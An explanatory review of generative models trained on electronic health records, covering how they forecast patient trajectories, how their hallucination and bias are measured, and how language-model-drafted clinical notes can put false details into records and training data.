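# Hallucination and bias in generative models trained on real-world clinical data

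## What are generative patient models, and how do they turn health records into forecasts?

A generative patient model is a machine-learning model, trained on many people's medical histories, that can write a new history or continue an existing one. It takes a patient's diagnoses, tests and treatments to date and generates a possible sequence of later ones, with a time for each. It uses the same technique as chatbots, but with medical events instead of words. Researchers use these models to forecast illness and create artificial records for study, and some hope to use them to choose between treatments.

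Such a model can have two faults, hallucination and bias. Hallucination is generated content that is invalid, impossible, or presented as fact without support in the source. Bias is a systematic distortion that can come from gaps in the data or from how doctors treated patients in the past. When this distortion carries over into the model's output, it is called bias propagation. A forecast that does not come true is not a hallucination. If patients have a 20% risk of a stroke, the model should generate a stroke in one in five of their possible futures, even though most of these patients will not have one.

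### What a health record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments and notes. EHRs are a type of real-world data, which is health data collected during ordinary care or billing. In a controlled trial, by contrast, a protocol determines who gets which treatment and when results are measured.

One of the largest collections of health records is Cosmos, which the American software company Epic runs for health systems that use its record software. In August 2025 it held data on more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters (office visits, hospital stays and other contacts), according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025).

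These files document care and its billing, so they reflect health only indirectly. The procedure codes in Cosmos are billing codes. A medication entry in the data that Waxler and colleagues used is a doctor's order, and the patient may never have taken the drug. A diagnosis code can mean that a doctor suspected a disease and ordered a test to rule it out, so for some evaluations they counted a disease only when its code appeared at two separate encounters. If a patient goes to a hospital outside the network, the file stays empty, as it does for a patient who is well. Cosmos consistently captures deaths in hospitals but may miss deaths at home, according to Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) in *Curiosity-0826-4B*.

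A model that continues such a file therefore forecasts both the illness and the record-keeping. The review *Medical world models* (2026) describes the recorded future as "not purely biological".

### From a chart to a line of tokens

Before training, software converts each patient's file into a sequence of tokens. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, such as a diagnosis code, a range of test values or a time gap. Comet, the family of models that Waxler and colleagues trained on Cosmos, has a fixed vocabulary of 7,105 tokens. Under its rules, the file of an invented patient with heart failure would turn into something like this:

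| Event in the record | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Basic facts about the patient | sex; race; age bracket; bracket for the year in which the record starts |
| An office visit | start of office visit; department; end of office visit |
| Four months without contact | "3–6 months" |
| Admission to hospital | start of inpatient stay; department; main complaint |
| Diagnosis I50.23, a worsening of chronic heart failure | I50; 23 |
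| Blood test with low potassium | potassium test; lowest tenth of results |
| Order for furosemide, a diuretic, code C03CA01 | C03; CA; 01 |
| Discharge | end of inpatient stay |

The conversion loses information. Comet's software sorts the results of each laboratory test into ten groups of equal size, so a mildly raised value and a dangerously raised one can become the same token. Nagarathnam and colleagues later switched to 30 groups, with finer steps at the extremes. Cosmos records only the day of a diagnosis, and the software places the diagnosis at the start of the stay or of the day. A diagnosis made in the evening can therefore appear before the blood test that led to it. The converted records also leave out doctors' notes, images, vital signs, allergies and the less common procedures. For example, Comet cannot forecast a stem cell transplant because it has no token for one, though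 its successor gained one in 2026.

### Learning to predict the next token

Comet is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. At every position in a patient's history the network computes, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole history:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

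Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that actually followed. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave the true next token. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred.

The loss does not depend on whether the recorded event was correct, medically sensible or fair. Suppose doctors at many hospitals habitually order an unnecessary scan. A model that predicts the scan has a lower loss than one that does not, so training adjusts the parameters to give the scan a higher probability. This is the basic way that habits and errors in the records reach the model's output.

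Waxler and colleagues trained three Comet models, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, on a dataset of 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events (151 billion tokens), keeping back a tenth of the patients for testing. They found that the best number of parameters for a given amount of computation, C, grew in proportion to C^0.520 and the best number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.512, so model and data should grow at about the same pace. As the loss fell, scores on clinical tasks improved along a smooth S-shaped curve. A larger model therefore imitates the records better, which helps in forecasting what they will contain, but this gives no reason to expect that size alone will remove a distortion the records share.

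### The main systems

Renc and colleagues introduced ETHOS, an early example of the method, in 2024, and Comet's designers borrowed parts of its token scheme. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025) describes a version of ETHOS trained on 269,741 patient timelines, a small fraction of Comet's data.

Delphi-2M is smaller still, with 2.2 million parameters, and uses far simpler histories. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and tested it unchanged on 1.93 million Danes. Each history consists of broad diagnosis codes at the age of first diagnosis, plus death, with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking as background. The model computes a daily rate for every disease. If the rates add up to λ, the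 chance that nothing happens for t days is e^(−λt), and the software draws the next event and the waiting time from those rates. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues also found biases that the model had learnt from its training data.

Epic has since renamed the Comet family Curiosity, and the largest Comet model is now called Curiosity-0226-1B. Nagarathnam and colleagues presented its successor, Curiosity-0826-4B, in November 2026. The new model has 4.3 billion parameters and twice the vocabulary, and it can take in histories twice as long. Its data cover 49 million children and include blood pressure, weight and recorded deaths.

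All of these models read and write codes. Other developers write a patient's history as ordinary text and give it to a language model, which answers in sentences. The Genie Digital Twin, a forecasting model for cancer patients, takes its histories in this form. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a hybrid that predicts events and drafts clinical narratives. The choice between codes and text affects what can go wrong. Because a code model can only arrange items from a fixed list, an event it invents looks exactly like a real entry. A language model isn't limited to a list, so it can also invent a plausible reason for a treatment when no doctor recorded one.

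### One history, a hundred futures

To get a forecast, the user gives the model a patient's history up to a chosen point, such as the discharge in the table above. The model computes the probability of each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, a second run from the same starting point can produce a different future.

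*Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), a commentary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows how simulated futures become a forecast. In its example, the model generates 100 possible futures for one patient. The patient is readmitted within 30 days in 60 of them, so the software reports a 60% risk of readmission.

That figure is a frequency in a simulation, and it matches the patient's real risk only if readmissions happen as often in the simulated futures as in real ones. Some of the error may come from chance. With 100 futures and a model probability of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a second run could easily give 55% or 65%. Simulating more futures reduces this error, but not the gap between the model's probability and the real one. If the training data came mostly from hospitals that readmit patients readily,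 and this patient lives near one that does not, then simulating ten thousand futures will give a precise estimate that is too high.

The counting rule matters as well. Comet writes a limited number of tokens, and some futures break off before day 30. Waxler and colleagues compute the risk as

futures with the event ÷ (futures with the event + futures that reach the end date without it)

Suppose that, of the 100 futures, 60 contain a readmission, 30 reach day 30 without one, and 10 break off before either happens. The reported risk is 60/90, or 67%, because the calculation leaves out those 10. Futures that break off after a readmission still count, so frequent breaks push the estimate up.

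Counting simulated futures is too coarse for rare events. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) consider an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient at ten times that risk will still have no events in 100 simulated futures more than 90% of the time, so counting will usually fail to distinguish that patient from others. They propose using the probabilities that the model computes as it generates each future. One of their two methods, REACH, blocks the event from being generated, records the probability pᵢ that it would have had at each step i, and combines these probabilities as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Solo and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the model's own probability on average and is never noisier than counting, though the model's probability may still be wrong for the patient. Across 11 outcomes, their methods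 matched the accuracy of 100 counted futures with 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer generated tokens at the median, and more than 80 times fewer for the rarest outcomes.

Simulated futures also tend to drift away from real ones as they get longer, because the model predicts each new event partly from events it has already generated. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) measured this drift on 14-day courses of 670 patients. The distance between simulated and real event frequencies, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), grew by about 0.04 each time the generated sequence doubled in length, even after the model was recalibrated. The model in *FlatASCEND* (2026) has a different problem. It gets the share of simultaneous events nearly right but generates too few of the long gaps between outpatient visits, and its histories span a median of 10 days,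 compared with 154 days for real ones.

### Measuring the forecasts: AUC and calibration

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a patient correctly given a 60% risk would now be given 30%. This can change which patients get treated if a doctor uses a fixed risk threshold.

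Generative models rank patients by risk about as well as models built for a single task, and sometimes better. For 30-day readmission, the largest Comet model reached an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best purpose-built model that Waxler and colleagues trained. Comet's successor reached 0.799. Comet did worse than purpose-built models at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and its developers could not explain why. Delphi-2M's AUC averages about 0.76 across diseases and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It predicts diabetes less well than a single standard blood test.

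A high AUC does not show what the model has detected. Comet flagged many patients weeks before their doctors recorded a diagnosis, but Waxler and colleagues caution that their analysis cannot separate early signs of disease from signs that doctors were already investigating it. If the model is detecting those investigations, its prediction is of little use to a doctor who already suspects the disease.

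Calibration looks good on average in several tests. Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely match the observed ones in five-year age brackets. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* is a retrospective study of 3,000 people sent home from emergency departments. The simulated and observed frequencies of the steps that followed differed by a median of 1.3 percentage points. Curiosity also ranked patients by their risk of returning and being admitted far better than a conventional model did (AUC 0.83 against 0.70). However, such averages can hide opposite errors in different groups of patients, and Waxler and colleagues did not examine subgroups.

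A single simulated history is not a reliable forecast of one patient's life, even when the model's average disease rates are accurate. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to simulate one future for each of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60. The resulting disease rates at ages 70 to 75 matched the real ones well. But only 17% of the diagnoses in the first simulated year were correct, and less than 14% were correct after twenty years. Guesses based on age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time.

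### Three uses

The same model can serve three purposes, and they demand different things of it.

Synthetic data are generated records used in place of, or added to, real patients' records, often to protect privacy. The collection as a whole should have the right patterns without exposing any real person. Shmatko and colleagues generated complete health histories from birth and found that they had the usual disease rates at each age and resembled the training data no more than other real people's histories did. In *InterGenEHR+* (2026), a clinician describes a scenario in plain language and the system produces matching records of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

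A forecast for one patient has to be calibrated for similar patients in the same hospital and period. Developers often use the term "digital twin" for a model of an individual patient that is used to forecast that patient's course, sometimes under different treatments.

If you add a drug order to a patient's history and let the model continue, the result shows what tended to follow when doctors ordered that drug in the past, for the patients they chose to give it to. Recommending a treatment requires knowing what the drug would do for this patient compared with the alternative, which is a question about cause and effect. Waxler and colleagues leave such "what-if" questions to future work. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, likewise treat forecasting, simulating a treatment, comparing treatments and planning care as separate capabilities, each needing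 its own evidence. They screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a model of changing patient states. They conclude that most work in the field is still retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical.

### What is in clinical use in late 2026

In February 2026, a review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* found no description of a generative patient model in clinical deployment. That same month, researchers at institutions that contribute to Cosmos gained access to Curiosity, and by August twenty organizations were working to validate it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic plans to build Curiosity into its record software in March 2027 and has promised a case-by-case evaluation before any daily use. Nagarathnam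 and colleagues list prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the moment of the forecast, among the work still to be done.

Curiosity is probably the model of this kind closest to routine care, but it is not yet in routine use. Two related technologies already are. More than 300 healthcare organizations use Epic's language-model summaries of patient charts, where the danger is a false statement about the patient's past. Nearly 60 have a tool called Best Care Choices for My Patient, which shows doctors how similar patients in Cosmos responded to different treatments at the moment they are choosing one. Fierce Healthcare describes the tool as an analysis of observational data and does not mention simulated futures.

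## When is a generated medical event a hallucination, and how common are they?

Hallucination rates for generated patient records range from a few events in a million to nearly every record, depending on what counts as a hallucination. Researchers can check whether a code exists in the official list, whether a value is physiologically possible, whether anyone in a database of real patients has had the same combination of traits, or whether the patient's own later record shows that an event took place.

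### Four cases

| Case | Invented example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not exist | The heart-failure code I50 with the ending 77, which is not on the official list | Yes |
| The value or the order of events is impossible | A lower blood pressure that exceeds the upper one; an office visit after the patient's death | Yes |
| No real patient has this combination of traits | A newborn with a long history of smoking; a widower of 83 with gout, asthma and a broken wrist | The newborn is one; the widower may simply be new |
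| The event is plausible but did not happen | A stroke in the simulated future of a patient who stays well | No |

A generated event that is plausible but did not happen is an ordinary forecast error, which even a perfect model makes. For patients with a 20% risk of stroke, such a model will simulate a stroke that doesn't happen in 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8) and miss one that does in another 16%, so a single simulated future is wrong about the stroke 32% of the time. To avoid every false stroke, a model would have to generate no strokes at all, which would make every patient's estimated risk zero.

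If strokes occurred in 40% of the simulated futures, the model would be badly calibrated, but detecting this would require data from many patients. A simulated stroke would become a hallucination if software copied it into the patient's chart as a past event.

Real records also contain impossible entries. Waxler and colleagues report that in the data used to build Comet, 0.2% of laboratory results have a collection time later than the result time, and 0.1% of encounters start outside the patient's lifetime. A model can therefore generate an impossible entry by imitating its data correctly.

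### Codes that do not exist

Comet generates a diagnosis as a series of tokens, so it can combine individually valid tokens into a code that doesn't exist. Waxler and colleagues generated 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and counted the invalid events. They counted a diagnosis or medication as invalid if its tokens did not form a real code, a laboratory test if no result followed it, and the start of an encounter if no department followed it.

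| Share of invalid events | 62 million parameters | 119 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.057% | 0.029% | 0.011% |
| Medications | 0.037% | 0.023% | 0.0087% |
| Laboratory results | 0.0016% | 0.0009% | 0.0002% |
| Encounter headers | 0.012% | 0.011% | 0.006% |

About one in 9,000 diagnosis codes generated by the largest model does not exist. At that rate, a synthetic copy of Comet's dataset, which holds 17 billion diagnoses, would contain nearly two million such codes. The test also left out futures that did not reach the end of the year within 2,000 tokens, so its results are less informative about patients with very many recorded events.

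This kind of hallucination is easy to remove, because software can compare every code with the official list. A generator's design can also prevent it. *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency* (Zhou, Catic and colleagues, 2026) describes Coogee, a generator trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database from a hospital in Boston. Coogee has a single token for each medical concept, so it never assembles a code from pieces and cannot produce one that does not exist. Its 31,901 tokens include 18,837 diagnoses, 11,360 procedures, 1,167 medications and 461 laboratory tests. A further rule allows only a result token to follow a laboratory test.

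The drawback is a vocabulary more than four times the size of Comet's. In a first version, the numbers that represent the tokens made up 55% of the trainable parameters, so Zhou and colleagues had to compress them. To help the model with rare codes, they also gave it fixed descriptions of each concept, drawn from medical definitions and a database of links between drugs, diseases and biological processes.

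Neither approach deals with meaning. The code for a pregnancy is valid in any file, including that of a six-year-old boy.

### Impossible values and missing extremes

In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated measurements stay within reasonable limits. EHR2Path is a language model that reads a hospital stay as structured text and simulates the rest hour by hour. Like Coogee, it was trained on MIMIC-IV.

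For each vital sign and laboratory test, a value broke the range limit if it was below the 1st percentile or above the 99th percentile of the real data. A change from one reading to the next counted as a jump if it was larger than 99% of real changes. Two checks flagged contradictory blood pressure readings and drugs that switched on and off unusually often.

| Check | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
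| Emergency vital signs: outside range | 0.47% | 1.07% |
| Emergency vital signs: jumps | 0.39% | 1.08% |
| Intensive care vital signs: outside range | 0.28% | 1.69% |
| Intensive care vital signs: jumps | 0.08% | 0.98% |
| Intensive care: contradictory blood pressure | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| Hospital laboratory tests: outside range | 0.23% | 1.55% |
| Hospital laboratory tests: jumps | 2.69% | 4.58% |
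| Intensive care infusions and other inputs: frequent switching | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Hospital medications: frequent switching | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that the simulations are clinically plausible and behave much like the real data. The low rates show that the simulations do not contain many extreme values, but they are not evidence of accuracy. By construction, one or two in a hundred real values should fall outside the range, so a faithful generator would produce such values about as often. EHR2Path's simulated intensive care stays had one-sixth as many extreme values as real stays and one-twelfth as many sudden jumps.

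Some of the missing extremes may be errors in the real records, which a model should not reproduce. An upper blood pressure below the lower one is a measurement or recording error, so the simulated rate of 0.00% is better than the real rate of 0.17%. Loose sensors and typing mistakes also produce extreme readings. If such errors accounted for the whole difference, the simulated stays would be cleaner than the real records and no less accurate.

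The model probably also loses genuine extremes. A very fast heartbeat or a sudden fall in blood pressure is common in patients who are getting worse, and the simulated patients seem to do too well. In a test of whether patients would leave intensive care within three days, the simulation discharged 109 of 500 too early and missed or delayed the discharge of only 46.

The results for deaths fit this pattern but are weaker evidence for it. Among patients who died within 24 hours, the same version of EHR2Path simulated the death in only 16% of cases. But death within a day is rare even in intensive care, so a well-calibrated model would also miss most deaths in a single simulated future. A more direct test would check whether the simulations contain enough of the extreme readings that a second measurement or an urgent treatment had confirmed.

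### Records that match no real patient

Much synthetic health data comes in tables with one row per person. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) measured how many of these rows correspond to no real person. They started from 12 health datasets, ranging from 30,662 to about four million records, including a birth registry in Ontario, hospital discharges from five US states, a Canadian health survey and reports of drug side effects.

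They made 6,354 versions of these datasets, each keeping all of a dataset's records but only some of its columns. They drew 10,000 records at random from each version and used them to train seven kinds of generator, ranging from decision trees to neural networks. Each of the resulting 44,478 generators produced ten synthetic datasets of 10,000 records.

A synthetic row counted as a hallucination if no record in the full version of the dataset matched it in every column, with numbers sorted into ranges first. The hallucination rate was

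rows with no exact match in the full dataset ÷ all synthetic rows

A generated row that matched someone outside the training sample did not count as an error, because the full dataset was treated as the whole population.

Hallucination rates ranged from 0.3% to 100%, with a median of 99.1%. They rose with the complexity of the data, which depended on the number of columns and how many different values each could take. Each additional unit of complexity raised the odds of a hallucination by 3% to 16%, depending on the generator. For decision trees, which had the lowest rates, the increase was 7%, so ten units roughly doubled the odds.

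Pilgram and colleagues expected hallucinations to make the data less useful for training prognostic models, which predict a patient's outcome. They trained boosted decision trees and a small neural network on the synthetic rows and tested them on 10,000 real records that the generators had not seen. The hallucination rate had almost no effect on the models' performance. With six of the seven generators, it had no detectable effect on the AUC of the boosted trees. With the seventh, each extra percentage point of hallucinations lowered the AUC by 0.0002, so a rise from 0% to 100% would lower it by only 0.02. The hallucination rate affected the neural network with two generators, and by even less.

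This estimate rests on only 20% of the trained generators, because in most of the datasets nearly every row was a hallucination and there was too little variation to study. Models trained on synthetic data could still perform worse than those trained on real data. On the Canadian COVID-19 dataset, the median AUC of the boosted trees fell from 0.957 with real training data to 0.771 with synthetic data. On the Californian dataset, it fell from 0.810 to 0.666, although the neural network's AUC fell by only 0.030. The hallucination rate did not capture whatever in the synthetic data caused these losses.

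### Is "absent from the population" a good definition?

The definition mostly measures novelty. Twenty columns with four possible values each allow 4²⁰ (about a trillion) different rows, more than any population could fill.

Imagine a perfect generator, which produces every row with exactly its true probability. If a row has probability p, the chance that nobody in a population of N people matches it is

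(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

A combination that occurs in one person in 10 million has about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of being absent from a population of one million. When most combinations are that rare, most of a perfect generator's rows will count as hallucinations.

Few of next year's real hospital patients would exactly match a record in this year's database across hundreds of columns. The 99.1% rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same rate for a new group of real patients. The study includes Washington State discharges from both 2007 and 2008, which could provide this baseline for the columns the two years share.

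A generator that copied its training data would also have a hallucination rate of 0%, because every row would match a real person, but the copies would expose those people's medical details. An impossible row can go uncounted too, if a typing error has put the same row into the real database.

Pilgram and colleagues chose exact matching because it requires no arbitrary threshold for how similar two patients must be, and no list of medical rules for each dataset. It also catches nearly all impossible records, since these rarely have a match. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and that recipients of a synthetic dataset can seldom compare it with the whole population. They recommend checking separately for obvious contradictions, such as prostate cancer in a woman, because these damage trust even if they do not affect a prognostic model.

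They think the effect is small because many unmatched rows are odd only in columns that have little to do with the outcome, or in very rare values. If so, the result may not carry over to other uses. They mention trials that use synthetic patients as the comparison group. Researchers in these trials match each treated patient to a similar untreated one, so an odd record could matter more.

The 99.1% is therefore best read as an upper bound. It includes nearly all the impossible records and far more that may be reasonable.

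### Valid codes that do not fit together

Telling impossible patients from merely new ones takes medical judgement, which Zhou and colleagues tried to automate. They used Coogee to generate 18,071 synthetic patients, each starting from the age, sex and other background details of a real one. The synthetic data matched the real data closely on the usual statistical measures. The frequencies of single codes in the synthetic data explained 99% of the variation in the real frequencies, and the frequencies of pairs of codes in the same visit explained 94%.

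Three clinicians then read 20 real and 20 synthetic records without knowing which were which, and found inconsistencies in 45% to 60% of the synthetic ones. Two of them judged whether the diagnoses, tests and treatments in each record made sense together. They noticed that major depression and nicotine dependence came up too often, but their scores for real and synthetic records overlapped heavily. The third clinician checked rules, such as whether laboratory values fitted the diagnoses, and judged all 20 real records plausible but only 8 of the synthetic ones.

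Since nobody can read 18,000 records this way, Zhou and colleagues gave the task to Qwen3-30B, a language model that runs on a local computer. It scored each record from 1 to 10 for three things: whether the events suited the patient's age and sex, whether each treatment had a diagnosis or test result to justify it, and whether the timing was realistic. Only records with a score of 7 or more stayed in the dataset. The clinicians and three other language models then scored a new round of real and synthetic records, with these average results:

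| Reviewer | Real, round 1 | Synthetic, before audit | Real, round 2 | Synthetic, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 7.45 | 6.15 | 6.45 | 6.00 |
| Clinician 2 | 6.30 | 4.80 | 5.50 | 4.05 |
| Clinician 3 (checked rules) | 8.10 | 5.60 | 6.90 | 5.80 |
| GPT-5 | 6.25 | 4.80 | 6.10 | 5.15 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.25 | 4.85 | 8.05 | 5.75 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 7.50 | 5.30 | 7.15 | 6.70 |

Zhou and colleagues stress that the gap between real and synthetic records narrowed. For the clinician who checked rules, it shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1, but mainly because scores for the real records fell by 1.2. Scores for the synthetic records rose by only 0.2. The other two clinicians scored the audited records slightly lower than the unaudited ones. The clearest gains were in the scores given by language models, above all Qwen-3-Max, which belongs to the same family as the auditor. However, the share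 of synthetic records that the rule-checking clinician found plausible rose from 40% to 65%. The audit probably removes some contradictions, but the clinicians' scores are weak evidence for this because the samples are so small.

Contradictions can also get past reviewers. As an example of a realistic record, Zhou and colleagues print the file of a synthetic woman in her late seventies who has heart bypass surgery. Clinicians and language models gave it an average of 7.7 out of 10. Around the time of the operation, the pH of her blood goes from 7.41 to 7.89 and back to 7.47 in about an hour and a half. People rarely survive a pH above 7.8. The figure also conflicts with the rest of the same blood sample. Blood pH follows from bicarbonate and carbon dioxide:

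pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

With her carbon dioxide pressure of 32 and a bicarbonate of about 25, the pH should be about 7.5. The discrepancy may come from how Coogee handles numbers. The model generates only a label for the tenth of the range a value falls in, such as "highest tenth", and software then picks a value at random within that tenth. The highest tenth can stretch from slightly raised to barely survivable, and the software picks each value independently.

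An audit for realism can also remove real kinds of patient. Models trained on the synthetic data predicted length of stay less well than models trained on real data (AUC 0.74 against 0.77), which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the auditor's removal of extreme cases. An auditor is likely to flag the same kinds of unusual patient that EHR2Path seems to generate too rarely. Strict rules carry a similar risk. For example, a rule that treats prostate cancer in women as impossible would delete the record of a transgender woman who has it.

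### Right frequencies, wrong relations

In some synthetic datasets every event is valid and every variable has the right distribution, but the variables do not relate to each other as they do in real patients. Take an invented intensive care unit where patients have low blood pressure in 16% of hours and receive a drug to raise it in 16% of hours. Doctors mostly give the drug when the pressure is low. A poor generator produces both at the right rate but independently of each other:

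| Share of hours | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, with the drug | 12% | 2.6% |
| Low pressure, without the drug | 4% | 13.4% |
| Normal pressure, with the drug | 4% | 13.4% |
| Normal pressure, without the drug | 80% | 70.6% |

Checking either variable alone would reveal no fault, since both totals are still 16%. Searching for impossible records would also reveal nothing, because all four situations occur in real patients. But anyone who studied the generated data would conclude that doctors give the drug without looking at the blood pressure.

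*Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2025) found a fault of this kind in two small generative models. One was a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, and the other was a reduced version of ETHOS. The study used monthly records of 8,916 people on HIV treatment and hourly records of 3,910 intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

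The models learned from the first 40 of 60 months, or the first 32 of 48 hours, and generated the rest. To imitate irregular care, Kuo and colleagues removed visits from the training data at random, leaving gaps of up to 35 months or 28 hours, but kept the test data complete. Even with the longest gaps, both models reproduced the distribution of each variable, such as the amount of virus in the blood or the dose of a drug. Neither model consistently reproduced the correlations between variables. The recurrent network preserved some of them when the gaps were moderate, and the small version of ETHOS was unreliable.

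The experiment shows that matching distributions do not guarantee matching relations, but it does not show that the method itself must fail. The models were tiny, with one or two layers, and trained for only ten passes through the data. The visits also went missing at random, whereas real gaps often depend on how ill the patient is. The HIV records appear to be synthetic themselves, since they come from an earlier project to generate artificial data from a European database.

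Larger models seem to do better. Waxler and colleagues compared how often pairs of events occurred in the same patient within a year, in Comet's generated futures and in reality. For the largest model, the two frequencies typically differed by a factor of roughly 1.3 for two diagnoses and 1.6 for a laboratory test and a procedure, and the match improved with model size. But a test of pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three values. In the bypass patient's blood sample, any two of the values (a carbon dioxide pressure of 32, a bicarbonate of 25 and a very high pH) could occur together, but all three could not.

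## How do invented details enter the training data, and do they build up?

A false detail can enter a health record when a language model invents it in a draft note and a doctor signs the note. The signed note then becomes the first evidence for the detail in the record. Later notes can repeat it, and software can turn it into a diagnosis code that a generative patient model then learns from.

Suppose a patient's father once had a heart attack. The patient could end up with one on file like this:

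| Step | What happens | What could catch the error | Evidence for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A language model writes that the patient had the heart attack | Software that compares each statement with the source notes | Several studies measured error rates |
| Signing | The doctor overlooks the mistake and signs | The doctor, by checking the draft against the chart | One small pilot compared AI drafts with doctors' own |
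| Copying forward | Another doctor starts the next note from the old text | A question to the patient | Inferred |
| Extraction | A second model reads the note and records I25.2, the code for an old heart attack | A search for the hospital stay and heart tests that a real heart attack would have left | Studies measured extraction errors, but the passing on of AI-written errors in routine work is inferred |
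| Training | A generative patient model learns from the code | A comparison with disease rates from another source | One study measured training on fully synthetic records, but the effect of scattered false details is inferred |

None of the studies described below followed a single detail through all five steps, so the whole route is inferred from measurements of its parts. Models that read notes can take in an invented detail directly, but Comet reads only codes, so a person or a program must code the detail before it can reach Comet.

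### How much model-written text reaches the record

Some hospitals already file model-written notes in large numbers. Duke University's health innovation institute (DIHI, 2026) describes a tool that writes a note about each patient's social needs at discharge and files it in the hospital's record system. The tool produced notes for 13,491 hospital stays between November 2025 and mid-2026. Clinicians gave the notes average quality scores above 4.75 out of 5, but these scores do not measure how many statements were false.

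About half of nonfederal US acute care hospitals used generative AI built into their record software by the end of 2025, according to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026). Doctors call up Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month. Idem Labs argues for outside evaluation of these tools, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The 16 million figure also counts summary views, not notes, and a summary that a doctor reads on screen affects the record only if the doctor then writes something based on it.

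### Errors in the draft

Kornblith (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old models, summarize 100 randomly chosen adult emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco, from 2012 to 2023. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 10% misstated information from the record and 47% left out something relevant. GPT-4 produced error-free summaries for 33% of visits, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

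The potential for harm to patients was low, averaging 0.57 out of 7. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. But these scores are a poor guide to how much the errors damage a dataset. If a note wrongly calls someone with a broken wrist a former smoker, the wrist is treated the same way, but a later study of smoking and lung cancer that uses the note will include a false value.

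Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, evaluated Epic's chart-summary tool, which is in current use, in seven hospitals and posted a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results. The 12% in the title is a share of statements, not of summaries. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% of them, an average of about seven flags among 60 statements per summary.

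The 12% therefore doesn't show progress since GPT-4's 42%, which is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination. If the flags were spread evenly, nearly every Mount Sinai summary would contain one. The comparison doesn't show that tools have become worse either, because the two studies used different records and judged the summaries differently.

The rate also depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector matched doctors' judgments on all but nine of 295 statements from five summaries (96.95%). At a rate of 11.79%, it would flag about 35 of the 295. If all nine mismatches were false alarms, a quarter of the flags would be wrong and the true rate would be about 9%. If all nine were missed hallucinations, the true rate would be about 15%. Five summaries are too few to settle which is closer, and Yesil Science overstates the evidence by describing nearly one in eight facts as fabricated.

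The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many notes repeat one another, but if one of the selected notes contains an error, the others may not contradict it. When the tool generated a replacement for a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so what a doctor reads, and perhaps copies, depends partly on which version appears.

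*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports a much lower rate. In this study, researchers at Tortus AI, a London company, tested the company's own system for summarising medical text. Respan (2026), a software vendor, gives the results as 1.47% hallucinations and 3.45% omissions, and adds that 44% of the hallucinations were major. In both this study and Kornblith's, hallucinations were especially common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what should happen next. An invented test or prescription in the plan could end up in a training dataset as care that the patient received.

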